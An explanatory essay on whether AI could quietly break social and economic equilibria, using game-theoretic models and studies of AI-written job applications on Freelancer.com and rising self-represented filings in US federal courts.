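# Could advanced AI disrupt social and economic equilibria without anyone noticing in time?

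## What it means for a society to rest on equilibria, and for AI to disturb one

A social equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that persists because no one gains by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. Drivers keep to one side of the road because other drivers do, and shops take banknotes because their suppliers do. Economists, sociologists and philosophers use the idea to explain how markets, money, law and custom can last for generations with nobody in charge of the whole. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance use it to describe a kind of harm in which AI systems change people's incentives and a pattern that many relied on breaks down, although no system malfunctions and nobody misuses one.

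The worry is that advanced AI could break patterns of this sort in hiring, in competition between shops, in the courts, even between states and their citizens, and that people might notice only when they can no longer undo the break. That is four claims in one:

1. The pattern really is an equilibrium. People keep to it because others do, and not because a law or a physical limit holds each of them to it separately.
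2. AI changes something that sustains the pattern.
3. The change escapes notice while there is still time to act on it.
4. Taking the change back does not bring the pattern back.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others, and different evidence bears on each. For example, price data may show the exact day a market changed but not whether it would change back.

### Patterns that hold themselves up

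The modern treatment starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on coordination problems, in which people can coordinate their actions to everyone's benefit in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together and can choose between Luigi's and Fabio's. Each gains 1 if they pick the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. This situation has multiple equilibria, both going to Luigi's or both going to Fabio's, and the payoffs don't determine which one they will reach. Schelling later found multiple equilibria in much larger groups. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists seminar attendance, jaywalking and bank runs among the model's applications.

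The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 theory of convention on Schelling's idea. He defined a convention as a regularity that everyone follows and expects others to follow. Everyone prefers that it be kept as long as nearly everyone keeps it, and some alternative would have worked as well. Lewis also required that people know all this. Tyler Burge objected that an isolated people's language would still be conventional even if they believed no other language was possible. If Burge is right, people can sustain a pattern for centuries without knowing that it could be otherwise, which makes it less surprising that they might fail to notice when the conditions sustaining it weaken.

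*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) argues that an institution is a rule that people have an incentive to follow, given that others follow it. Its plainest example is a highway with an official limit of 65 miles per hour on which many cars travel at up to 75. The police gain little by stopping a car at 67, and drivers who know that the police do stop cars above 75 gain little by going faster. The effective limit is therefore about 75, and it depends on the cost of enforcement. If enforcement became cheaper, the effective limit could change even if the statute did not.

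Their account of property shows that an equilibrium can also depend on a shared signal. Two people want the same piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get 0 each; if both leave it alone, they get 1 each; if only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they follow the rule that whoever came first may use the land, they avoid fighting, and if each has an even chance of coming first, they average 1.5 each. But the rule works only because both can tell who came first. If that becomes unclear, they may fight again, even though neither has changed their mind about property. Guala (2016), in *Understanding Institutions*, extends the approach to money and marriage.

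Searle, in *Status functions and institutional facts*, replied to this account that only rules that confer a status, such as the rule that makes a piece of paper count as money, can explain institutions. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, objected that defining institutions is separate from analysing them, and that behavioural outcomes are a poor basis for a definition. The worry about AI doesn't depend on a definition of institutions, so neither objection weakens it much. It requires only that many important patterns of behaviour last because people benefit from following them, given what others do.

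A more awkward objection is that people also follow conventions because they think they ought to, and punish those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a long dispute over whether Lewis left this out. People who feel bound by a custom will keep to it for a while after it stops benefiting them. That slows a collapse, but also helps to hide it, because their behavior doesn't immediately show that the incentive has gone.

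### A pattern that weakens before it breaks

In a simple model, a town has its own paper money, and each trader decides whether to accept the notes. A trader who accepts them can spend them at other shops that do, so the benefit equals x, the share of traders who accept. Accepting also requires checking each note for forgery, which reduces the benefit by c. A trader therefore gains x − c by accepting the notes and 0 by refusing them.

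Suppose that everyone accepts and c is 0.3. Each trader gains 0.7 and has no reason to stop. If nobody accepted, a trader who began alone would lose 0.3, so universal refusal is also an equilibrium. A tipping point is the level of a condition, or the share of people changing, beyond which a pattern moves to another equilibrium by itself. Here it is x = c, between the two equilibria. When more than 30% of traders accept, the rest gain by accepting too and start to do so, but when fewer than 30% accept, those who still do are losing by it and stop.

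Now forgeries improve, and checking a note takes twice as much effort. With c at 0.6, each trader still gains 0.4 by accepting notes, so everyone keeps accepting them, and a count of the shops that take them would show no change. But a rumour could now end the currency by scaring off just over 40% of traders, when before it would have had to scare off more than 70%.

Once c, the cost of checking, passes 1, accepting notes loses money even when everyone accepts them, and the currency collapses without any rumour. If someone then invents a machine that brings c back down to 0.3, the notes still don't return, because a lone trader who accepted them would have nowhere to spend them. This is hysteresis, which means that restoring the old conditions does not restore the old equilibrium.

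| Cost of checking (c) | Who accepts | What it would take to change that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | everyone | more than 70% drop out at once |
| 0.6 | everyone | more than 40% drop out at once |
| 0.9 | everyone | more than 10% drop out at once |
| 1.1 | no one | the cost has to fall first |
| 0.3 again | no one | more than 30% return at once |

The lack of warning before the collapse depends partly on the assumption that all traders face the same cost. If their costs differ widely, those with the highest costs leave early, and people can see that they have gone. Whether there is a warning also depends on what people measure. A count of shops wouldn't show the change from 0.3 to 0.6, but a survey asking traders how long they spend checking notes would show it immediately. Some researchers hope to find early-warning signals in a system's fluctuations, without needing to know the costs.

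The currency's collapse in this model can be reversed, but hysteresis means that someone has to organise or pay for the return. A mayor could revive the currency by getting a third of the traders to start accepting it again on the same Monday, or by paying each trader a little more than 0.3 to accept it.

### One person in a crowd of a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) focused on the differences between people. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who have to act before that person will. In one example, a riot might start in a square holding 100 people, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

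If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter and the riot ends. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process is at equilibrium when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As the spread of the curve widens, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is still 25. Granovetter remarked that people would never blame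 so slight a cause. This matters for the third claim on the list above because people may see a collapse and still not know which change to reverse.

In Granovetter's model, people join a riot as soon as enough others have, and never before. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets people err occasionally, at an average rate of about 3% in one version, and most of the unpredictability disappears. If nobody has a threshold of 1, someone with a higher threshold eventually joins by mistake and the riot continues. The same errors can set off groups that looked permanently stuck, which Macy and Evtushenko suggest may help to explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. The effects of chance grew stronger in larger groups.

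So the story of the single altered person is a poor guide to a country of millions, where there is always somebody unusual enough to fill a gap. Tipping can still happen despite this correction, and it has some support outside computer models. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Damon Centola and others in which a minority committed to a different convention could bring the whole group over once it passed a critical size. It also cites smoking in public, which became unacceptable largely through informal disapproval, well before comprehensive bans. Other norms stay the same for very long periods. None of this lets anyone predict where the tipping point of a real institution lies.

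### What AI can alter

In terms of the town and its banknotes, AI can do three things to a game that people are already playing.

AI can disturb an equilibrium by making an action easier. Many patterns depend on friction, the time, effort or money an action takes. Restaurants can hold a table on request because few diners would bother to reserve at six places and choose later. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027 when that restraint has gone. Three competing AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure seats for their users, the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing software treats the bookings as demand. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although each system has done its job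 and each step is a reasonable response to the one before.

AI can also make a participant dispensable. A landowner who needs harvesters has a reason to keep them fed and willing to work. A machine that brings in the crop removes that reason, even if the landowner wishes them no harm. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis applies the same reasoning to people in general, who would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaced them.

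AI can also add faster players. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can make changes in days that take an organisation months, while new skills, laws and customs take weeks to years. If a pattern relies on slow correction, by a regulator or by customers who gradually learn to go elsewhere, it may settle into a new form before the correction arrives. The booking systems are both fast and cheap to run, and real cases will often mix the three kinds of disturbance.

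In the talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind said that even a technology that stopped improving today would change the equilibrium, because people can already do new things with it and will change their behaviour accordingly.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call this way of looking at harm the structural perspective. It asks how a technology shapes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Analysts had mostly sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The interlocking timetables required quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and on one prominent reading this helped bring on the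 war, although the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute this. For AI, they describe a state that fears its rival can now use AI to find its hidden missiles and submarines. That state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the fighting that followed need not involve any AI.

Their test for a structural risk is whether the danger would have been much the same even if any one person had behaved better. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask what made an avalanche's slope so steep than what set the avalanche off. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, draws a similar comparison with the 2008 financial crisis, which arose from the combined decisions of many institutions rather than the actions of any one bank.

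Incentives also affect the people who build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the Uber test car that killed a person in 2018. Its sensors detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared jerky stops would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Commercial pressure therefore contributed to what looked like a technical accident. But this structural view is easy to apply after the event, because almost any harm has incentives somewhere in its history. It helps predict harm only if someone specifies beforehand which incentive matters and what would happen if it changed.

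Trivedi and colleagues try for that kind of precision with what they call equilibrium selection risk. Every equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which people's adjustments lead to it. With c at 0.3, the basin of universal acceptance in the banknote town is every share above 30%. Deploying a powerful AI system may push a society out of one basin and into another. If W stands for how well off people are, the risk is

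W(old equilibrium) − W(new equilibrium).

Suppose a forging program raises the cost of checking from 0.3 to above 1. Each trader's gain falls from 0.7 to zero, so the risk is 0.7 per trader. An AI system can pose this risk even when it does exactly what its designers and users want, because the harm comes from how other people respond.

The definition gives the size of the loss if the shift occurs but not the probability of the shift, and most people mean both when they talk about risk. It also leaves open how to compute W. Trivedi and colleagues allow either the sum of everyone's payoffs or the payoff of the worst-off, and the same change can be a loss by one measure but not by the other.

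### Equilibria worth breaking

The figure can be negative, and then the disturbance is an improvement. A stable pattern can be a bad one. In a town where every official takes bribes and every citizen pays them, no one gains by being the first to stop. The stag hunt, an example that goes back to Rousseau, has the same structure. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, worth 2 to each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, and one who hunts hares gets 1 whatever the others do. If all of them hunt hares, all could be better off, but no hunter gains by changing alone. Leibo and colleagues note that maladaptive norms can also become entrenched. A technology that let the hunters trust each other, or let citizens report bribes at no risk, would disturb an equilibrium and leave people better off.

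So evidence that AI has upset an arrangement is not enough to show harm. We also need to know who benefited from the old arrangement and who benefits from the new one.

An optimist can also argue that competition will solve the problem, because people abandon systems that work badly and better arrangements win. Trivedi and colleagues answer that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions. The parties have to meet repeatedly and recognise one another, they need reputations and ways to punish, and selection has to work faster than the damage builds up. They argue that dealings with AI systems are often anonymous or pass through intermediaries, and that a developer can retrain a system or deploy it behind a shell company. This describes some markets better than others. A restaurant, for example, could restore most of the conditions for cooperation by taking bookings only from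 verified diners and charging them for not turning up.

### Three meanings of "too late"

People who say that society may notice too late can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The change may go unnoticed if the town's traders all keep accepting notes while the cost of checking doubles and nobody measures it. Better measurement would solve this problem, provided someone knows what to measure. Forecasting the change is harder. Trivedi and colleagues argue that data from before a system's deployment cannot include people's responses to it, and that a forecast can itself alter what people do, as when predicting an election result changes who votes.

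People may notice the change and still be unable to reverse it, or be unwilling to make the sacrifices that reversing it would require. Network effects, infrastructure and habit all keep a society in its new equilibrium. Loss of skill can too. If radiologists who rely on AI stop being able to read scans unaided, switching the AI off does not restore that ability. In theory, random deviations eventually move a population to whichever equilibrium best withstands them. But for some kinds of adjustment the wait grows exponentially with the size of the population, as Trivedi and colleagues note, so a nation would effectively never get there.

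The two often combine in the Collingridge dilemma, which the technology writer David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology's consequences are hard to foresee while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they are undeniable, it is entrenched and hard to correct. Trivedi and colleagues use this to argue against waiting for proof of systemic failure. The dilemma is a good reason to watch closely and keep early deployments easy to withdraw, but a weak reason to hold back a particular technology, because it applies equally to every new technology, including those that turned out well.

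Finally, everyone may see the trouble and know of a remedy but be unable to apply it. This can happen simply because no one gains by acting alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. A legislature or regulator can change everyone's incentives at once within a country, but no such authority exists between countries.

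Societies can also fail to respond because earlier damage fell on the institutions that would have had to act. In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asks how near-term disruption of social and institutional structures would affect the ability to handle later risks from AI. A court system overwhelmed by filings, for instance, would struggle to rule on the cause of the overload. Coordination does sometimes succeed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which countries agreed to because they recognised a shared danger, even where they otherwise saw each other as competitors.

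## Job applications that no longer show who is able

An employer can't tell from applications alone who will do the work well. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how applicants can still show their ability through a costly signal, an act that reveals a hidden quality because it is easier for people who have that quality. Economists have mostly applied the idea to education, but it fits cover letters just as well, and there they have been able to follow the equilibrium before and after AI arrived.

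Suppose that writing a letter tailored to the job costs an able worker $10 in effort, because she quickly sees what the employer needs, and costs a less able worker $40. Employers assume that anyone who sends such a letter is able, and being thought able is worth $25 to an applicant. The able worker gains $15 by writing the letter, while the less able worker would lose $15 and so sends a standard letter instead. The employers' belief is therefore correct, and the pattern is an equilibrium. The letter needn't contain anything useful, because employers learn from the applicant's decision to write it.

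Now a language model cuts the cost of writing a tailored letter to $1 for able and less able workers alike. A less able worker gains $24 by writing one, so everyone does. If 30% of applicants are able, 30% of tailored letters come from able applicants, so reading the letters doesn't help an employer tell who is able. Employers stop paying extra for tailored letters. Applicants may still send them if employers would take the lack of one as a bad sign.

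The letter stops showing who is able once the less able worker can produce it for less than $25. If AI had cut the able worker's cost to $1 but the less able worker's only to $30, the less able would still stay out, and the letter would work as before at a tenth of the price. The old arrangement also had a cost, since able workers each spent $10 on something whose only use was to set them apart.

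### A minute and a half of care

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this pattern on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers worldwide apply with an asking price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They split the period at 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

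A language model measured tailoring by marking proposals from 0 to 2 on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the details of the post. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal pasted almost unchanged from an earlier one scored zero on those five. The measure of effort was the time between a worker's first click on the job post and their application. Before ChatGPT the average was just under a minute and a half, so this equilibrium depended on very little friction. Even a small clue was useful to employers because, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, they receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

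Before ChatGPT, a tailoring score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less. From March 2024, it helped only as much as asking for $14.85 less. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, even when Galdin and Silbert compared only proposals by the same person, and hired workers with better-tailored proposals more often finished the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, tailoring no longer predicted that outcome. The time a worker spent on the proposal still did, but employers can't see it. Among proposals written with an AI tool that the platform introduced in April 2023, those that took longer tended to be less tailored.

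The average score of the proposals rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and the scores became more spread out. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference.

A rival view is that clear writing simply makes an applicant's ability easier to see, in which case AI ought to help employers. Consistent with this, Wiles and colleagues found in an earlier experiment on a similar platform that software for correcting applicants' writing led to more hires without making employers less satisfied. Galdin and Silbert could test this view because four of their nine questions concerned general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. Before ChatGPT, employers paid more for tailored applications, but not detectably more for those general qualities. Spence's explanation therefore fits better, at least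 on the platform they studied.

### The same market with the letters taken out

Those results are all observed, but they don't show whether employers ended up hiring less able people, because nobody observes ability directly and AI was changing the work itself at the same time. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. They estimated a worker's chance of being hired at each combination of price and effort. They then inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the combination that worker chose. After also inferring how much employers valued ability, they simulated the market without letters, so that workers could compete only on price and their visible records.

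In this simulated market, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers are hired less partly because they also tend to have higher costs and so can't compete on price. Workers with both the highest ability and the highest costs are hit hardest, losing 24% of their hires. The change mostly affects who gets the work, since total surplus, the combined gain of workers and employers, falls by only 1%. Employers get less able workers but pay about 5% less, and workers no longer spend time on letters.

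The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas real employers in 2024 still valued tailoring more than half as much as before. The 19% and 14% figures are therefore estimates of the effect of losing the signal entirely, and nobody has measured such a shift in actual hiring.

### Callbacks in the first months

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform, Freelancer.com, in more detail. The platform launched its writing tool on 19 April 2023 without advance notice. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. The study could therefore compare workers with and without access, before and after the launch, using 5.8 million applications submitted over eight months for jobs in web programming and internet marketing.

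Access to the writing tool raised the tailoring of cover letters by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Workers who had tailored poorly before gained the most, and in Spence's model a signal fails under that condition. Workers sent over three quarters of the letters written with the tool within a minute of clicking on it.

The link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that employers start with applicants) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The drop came in the first month and lasted for the rest of the period. It was 51% among employers who had hired recently and 28.5% among the others, perhaps because recent hirers remembered more clearly what applications used to look like. Cui and colleagues also found that the link weakened by 36% for letters written without the platform's tool. Some of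 those writers were probably using ChatGPT, but others must have been people whose own careful work was now worth less because of what their competitors could do.

Employers turned to work histories instead. When deciding whom to call back, they gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews. Galdin and Silbert found a similar shift. Employers in their study valued a reputation one standard deviation better as much as a cut of about $28 in the asking price before ChatGPT, and $46 in 2024.

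| | Galdin and Silbert: simulated, no letters at all | Cui and colleagues: observed after the tool's launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a tailored letter | zero, by assumption | link with callbacks down 52% |
| Share of jobs filled | down 1.5% | no clear change |
| Wages | down 5% | no clear change |
| Hires from the top fifth by ability | down 19% | not measured |
| Hires from the bottom fifth by ability | up 14% | not measured |

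The stable wages and hiring rates are the best evidence that the market still worked, and the share of jobs completed didn't fall either. But employers can fill as many jobs at the same pay while choosing the wrong people, and completion is a rough measure of quality, particularly when a weaker programmer can use AI to help with the job as well as the letter. Five months is also a short time, and Cui and colleagues call their interpretation of the welfare effects preliminary.

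### Graduate jobs and college essays

Freelance coding is an unusual labour market, and evidence from ordinary hiring is less clear-cut. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, and let only some of them use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the firms, who didn't know about the two groups, gave the ChatGPT letters better marks, and weaker applicants gained most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the people who wrote them. ChatGPT had improved the routine parts of the letters but not the part about the applicant's motivation, which recruiters cared about most.

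That result deserves little weight today because the students used GPT-3.5 in the spring of 2024, and current AI models write far better. A second experiment, with 401 recruiters, is probably less outdated, since the recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters involved AI. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that the resulting loss of efficiency in matching people to jobs is up to 0.8%, a figure that also comes from a model.

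Another experiment covered job applicants and entrepreneurs pitching for investment. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that applicants' access to AI can make evaluators more or less accurate, depending on whether it helps experts or non-experts more. In this experiment, AI helped the weaker candidates slightly more, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that screening accuracy fell by 4 to 9% as a result. Evaluators noticed that they knew less, and Cowgill and colleagues found that they asked for 6 to 9% more of other, costlier information, such as background checks.

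Galdin and Silbert cite a 2022 study by Gandil and Leuven which found that college essays helped to show the quality of applicants. Losing that information could be more serious for universities than for employers on Freelancer.com, because universities can't fall back on reviews from earlier customers, though this is an inference rather than a measurement.

### Longer letters, harder tests

Several recent models describe what employers and applicants might do once a letter no longer shows who is able. Employers might come to expect longer applications. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a tailored page to $1 for able applicants and $2 for less able ones. One page would then show nothing, because anyone would spend $2 to gain $25. Thirteen pages would cost a less able applicant $26, so only able applicants would send them. Employers could identify able applicants as well as they did before AI, but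 each able applicant would spend $13 instead of $10, and somebody would have to read thirteen pages.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, proves that job applications can stop showing who is able, using a model that also includes the companies that sell the AI. When several companies offer the same tool, competition pushes the price down to running costs and applicants' signals still reveal ability. A single seller may earn more by serving less able applicants who want to pass for able ones. Employers can respond with evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial, but expanding such trials can backfire, because a monopolist may then switch from helping able applicants stand out to helping the others blend in. These are possibilities in a model with two kinds of worker, and no data yet show how common they are.

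Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, ask which hiring rule would be best for employers and applicants together. Employers in their model see an applicant's credentials and work history but have to infer other qualities from letters and take-home tasks, which some applicants can inflate more easily than others. The more this skill at inflating varies among people with equal records, the closer the best rule comes to ignoring the letters and tasks and hiring on the record alone. The proof covers every possible rule, including rules that hire an applicant with some probability. It assumes that skill at inflating an application is unrelated to skill at the job, which is plausible for surgeons but less so for programmers who will use AI at work.

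In the same model, an employer can keep demanding elaborate applications that no longer affect who gets hired, and lose nothing by it. The applicants bear the burden, and in the worst case the effort of applying offsets nearly all of the job's value to them.

Skills may suffer too. In Spence's classic model, people work too hard to stand out. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) summarises work by Cetemen and Ozdenoren, who find that when workers can buy and sell AI output, effort instead stops signalling ability and everyone invests too little in learning. But *Performance Manipulation* (2026) argues that employers can identify able candidates again if they test creative work and drop routine tasks that AI can complete. That would help only for as long as able people keep an advantage at creative work.

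### Employers noticed before anyone had measured it

Employers on Freelancer.com began giving less weight to tailored applications soon after ChatGPT's release. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before the release, a three-point higher tailoring score raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30 to 40%. The effect fell to about 10% after the platform launched its own tool. Few employers there hire often enough to learn from a run of bad hires. They may have concluded from news about AI, or from the sudden number of polished letters, that tailoring had become a weaker sign of ability.

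Researchers published the first measurements from the platform in the autumn of 2025, about two and a half years after the tool's launch. By March 2026 the economist Kessler was telling Fortune (2026) that cover letters had become cheap talk. The platform had the data all along, and anyone who looked for the decline in its records could have seen it within weeks.

Early notice kept employers from relying on tailored letters that no longer showed who was able. It didn't preserve the letters' value as a signal, and in a sense it destroyed what was left, because once employers discounted tailored letters, able applicants had less reason to write them with care. Each employer acted sensibly, but none could make letters take effort to write again. Withdrawing the platform's tool would have changed little while applicants could easily use ChatGPT.

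Still, hysteresis looks weaker here than in the town with its own banknotes, because an employer who wants a better signal can set applicants a supervised task without waiting for other employers to do the same. Institutions that must accept whatever the public sends them are less able to do this.

### Applicants with no history

Employers can use a work history in place of a cover letter only if the applicant has one. In Galdin and Silbert's data from Freelancer.com, workers who had never been hired on the site sent 12.5% of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterwards. For established workers, good reputations did predict good ratings, but in the model all of a worker's visible traits together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that letters had revealed. Someone with excellent reviews for building online shops may not know how to fix a particular database.

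Cui and colleagues warn that relying more on work histories may favour established workers over newcomers, and that first-time job seekers elsewhere could fare even worse because they have no reviews at all. In a theoretical paper described by Qian and Yu, Ashlagi and colleagues similarly conclude that as cover letters become less informative, firms rely more on experience and reject inexperienced applicants who would have done well.

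Counting how many newcomers find work might not reveal the damage, because employers could hire about as many as before but choose less able ones. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the change in hiring rates differed far less between groups with different visible records than between more and less able workers. Able newcomers bear most of the loss, while less able newcomers with equally blank profiles gain.

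The problem also reinforces itself, because people get a work history by being hired. An employer who tries out an unknown worker bears the risk, but every later employer can read the review. First reviews are therefore a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they helped provide it, and employers will provide too few. Galdin and Silbert suggest contracts that make short trial hires more attractive. Qian and Yu propose two routes into a job: direct entry for people with strong records and, for some of the rest, an optional task with a standard so high that less able applicants won't find it worth trying to meet, even with AI. In their model, the second route is worth having, but it admits few people, and fewer as differences in skill with AI grow.

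Interviews could help more. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with the help of AI-conducted interviews passed the final human interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. The AI interviews seemed especially informative for early-career technical jobs, where résumés are least informative. Jabarian and Reshidi find that letting applicants choose between a human and an AI evaluator can also restore a signal of ability, because stronger and weaker applicants choose differently. Both methods depend on applicants answering for themselves, which employers can check in a supervised room but not easily over video. They also help beginners only where employers still have openings for them.

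## Courts, public consultations and peer review overloaded by cheap submissions

A judge has to dispose of every claim brought to court, because people have a right to bring them, whereas an employer who receives 500 job applications can leave 450 unread. Agencies that invite public comments on a proposed rule and journals that accept manuscripts from anybody have similar but looser duties. These procedures stay workable partly because the effort they require limits how many people use them. Governments fund courts for roughly the usual number of claimants, and that number stays about the same as long as bringing a claim takes as much effort as it does now.

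Suppose a dismissed worker could win $5,000, and preparing the claim takes time and worry that she values at $1,000. Filing is worthwhile only if her chance of winning is above 20%. If AI reduces that burden to $50, filing is worthwhile at any chance above 1%, so many weak claims will arrive. But for someone who reads English with difficulty or works two jobs, the burden might have been $6,000, so even a claim certain to win wasn't worth bringing. AI lets that person file too. Whether the new claims are worse on average than the old ones depends on how many people of each kind there are.

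### When friction does a job

In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers friction bad by default. Most paperwork and most unpleasant phone calls waste time and stop people from doing things they ought to do, and he would gladly leave them to AI. But he considers some friction "load bearing", for five reasons. It can deter harmful acts such as fraud. It can protect a generous offer, like a shop's returns policy, from people who would exploit it on a large scale. It can make an act a credible signal because the act takes effort, as writing a cover letter did. It can ration other people's time where charging money would be awkward. And if one option becomes easier while the alternatives stay hard, people will drift towards it even if it is no better.

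The difficulty of suing mostly serves to ration the time of judges and defendants, since every claim takes hours from both. Mowshowitz expects that if AI made suing easy, threats to sue would become credible and laws that people now ignore would start to matter. Defendants would also get cheaper help, but he thinks this would only partly offset the effect. He also observes that people can take surprisingly long to start exploiting the lack of a barrier, and then do it quickly.

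### Why the queue stays short for so long

As filings rise steadily towards a tribunal's capacity, its backlog grows faster and faster. Suppose a tribunal decides cases one at a time and can manage 100 a week on average, with cases arriving at random and taking random amounts of time. Let r be arrivals divided by capacity, with r below 1. In the long run the queue must grow from n cases to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 to n, so having n + 1 cases pending is r times as likely as having n. The average number pending is therefore r/(1 − r), which is 4 cases at 80 filings a week, 9 at 90 and 99 at 99.

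| Cases arriving per week | Average number pending |
| --- | --- |
| 80 | 4 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 96 | 24 |
| 99 | 99 |
| 110 | no stable average: about 10 more every week |

When arrivals rise from 80 to 96 cases a week, the tribunal loses four fifths of its spare capacity, yet the 24 pending cases are little more than a day's work. With another four cases a week, the backlog grows without limit. A manager who watches the backlog gets hardly any warning, while one who compares arrivals with capacity can see the problem developing from the start. Real judges can also keep the backlog down by spending less time on each case, but the backlog doesn't show that change.

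A backlog clears once arrivals fall below capacity. If a tribunal that can hear 100 cases a week receives 110 a week for a year, it builds up a backlog of 520, which it can clear in about six months if arrivals then fall to 80. For the damage to last, the backlog has to cause something that sustains it. For instance, employers might start paying off weak claims because a hearing is two years away, which would reward people for bringing them. Long delays also discourage claimants, but the ones who give up may be those who most need the money.

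### American plaintiffs without lawyers

The largest body of evidence comes from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in the US federal courts, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before AI to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly.

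The growth also fit where AI would be expected to help. It was strong in civil rights and foreclosure cases, where people had often gone without a lawyer before, and almost absent in patent cases and others that need long expert work. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before AI. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year since 2019, some written by lawyers and some not. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

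Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls detection software a suspect method and objects to describing people as a burden on the courts for using the one resource they can afford. The count of cases doesn't rely on the detector, though. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that nobody has shown that these plaintiffs would have stayed away without AI. Consumer debt and defaults have also risen, and self-represented filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. Economic hardship may well explain part of the recent growth, but 13% over six years is small beside the 32% rise between 2024 and 2025. Shah and Levy don't claim to have measured a causal effect, because everyone got access to the models at the same time, leaving no comparison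 group.

So far the strain on courts appears mainly as more activity within each case. Each motion, response, order or hearing adds an entry to the record, and by spring 2025 the average self-represented case had 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. The average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5. The number of self-represented cases also grew, so the total entries they produced in each court rose by 158%. Yet the share of cases finished within 180 days hadn't changed. That could mean that courts had spare capacity and have been using it up, or that judges now give each document less attention, but we can't tell which from the durations.

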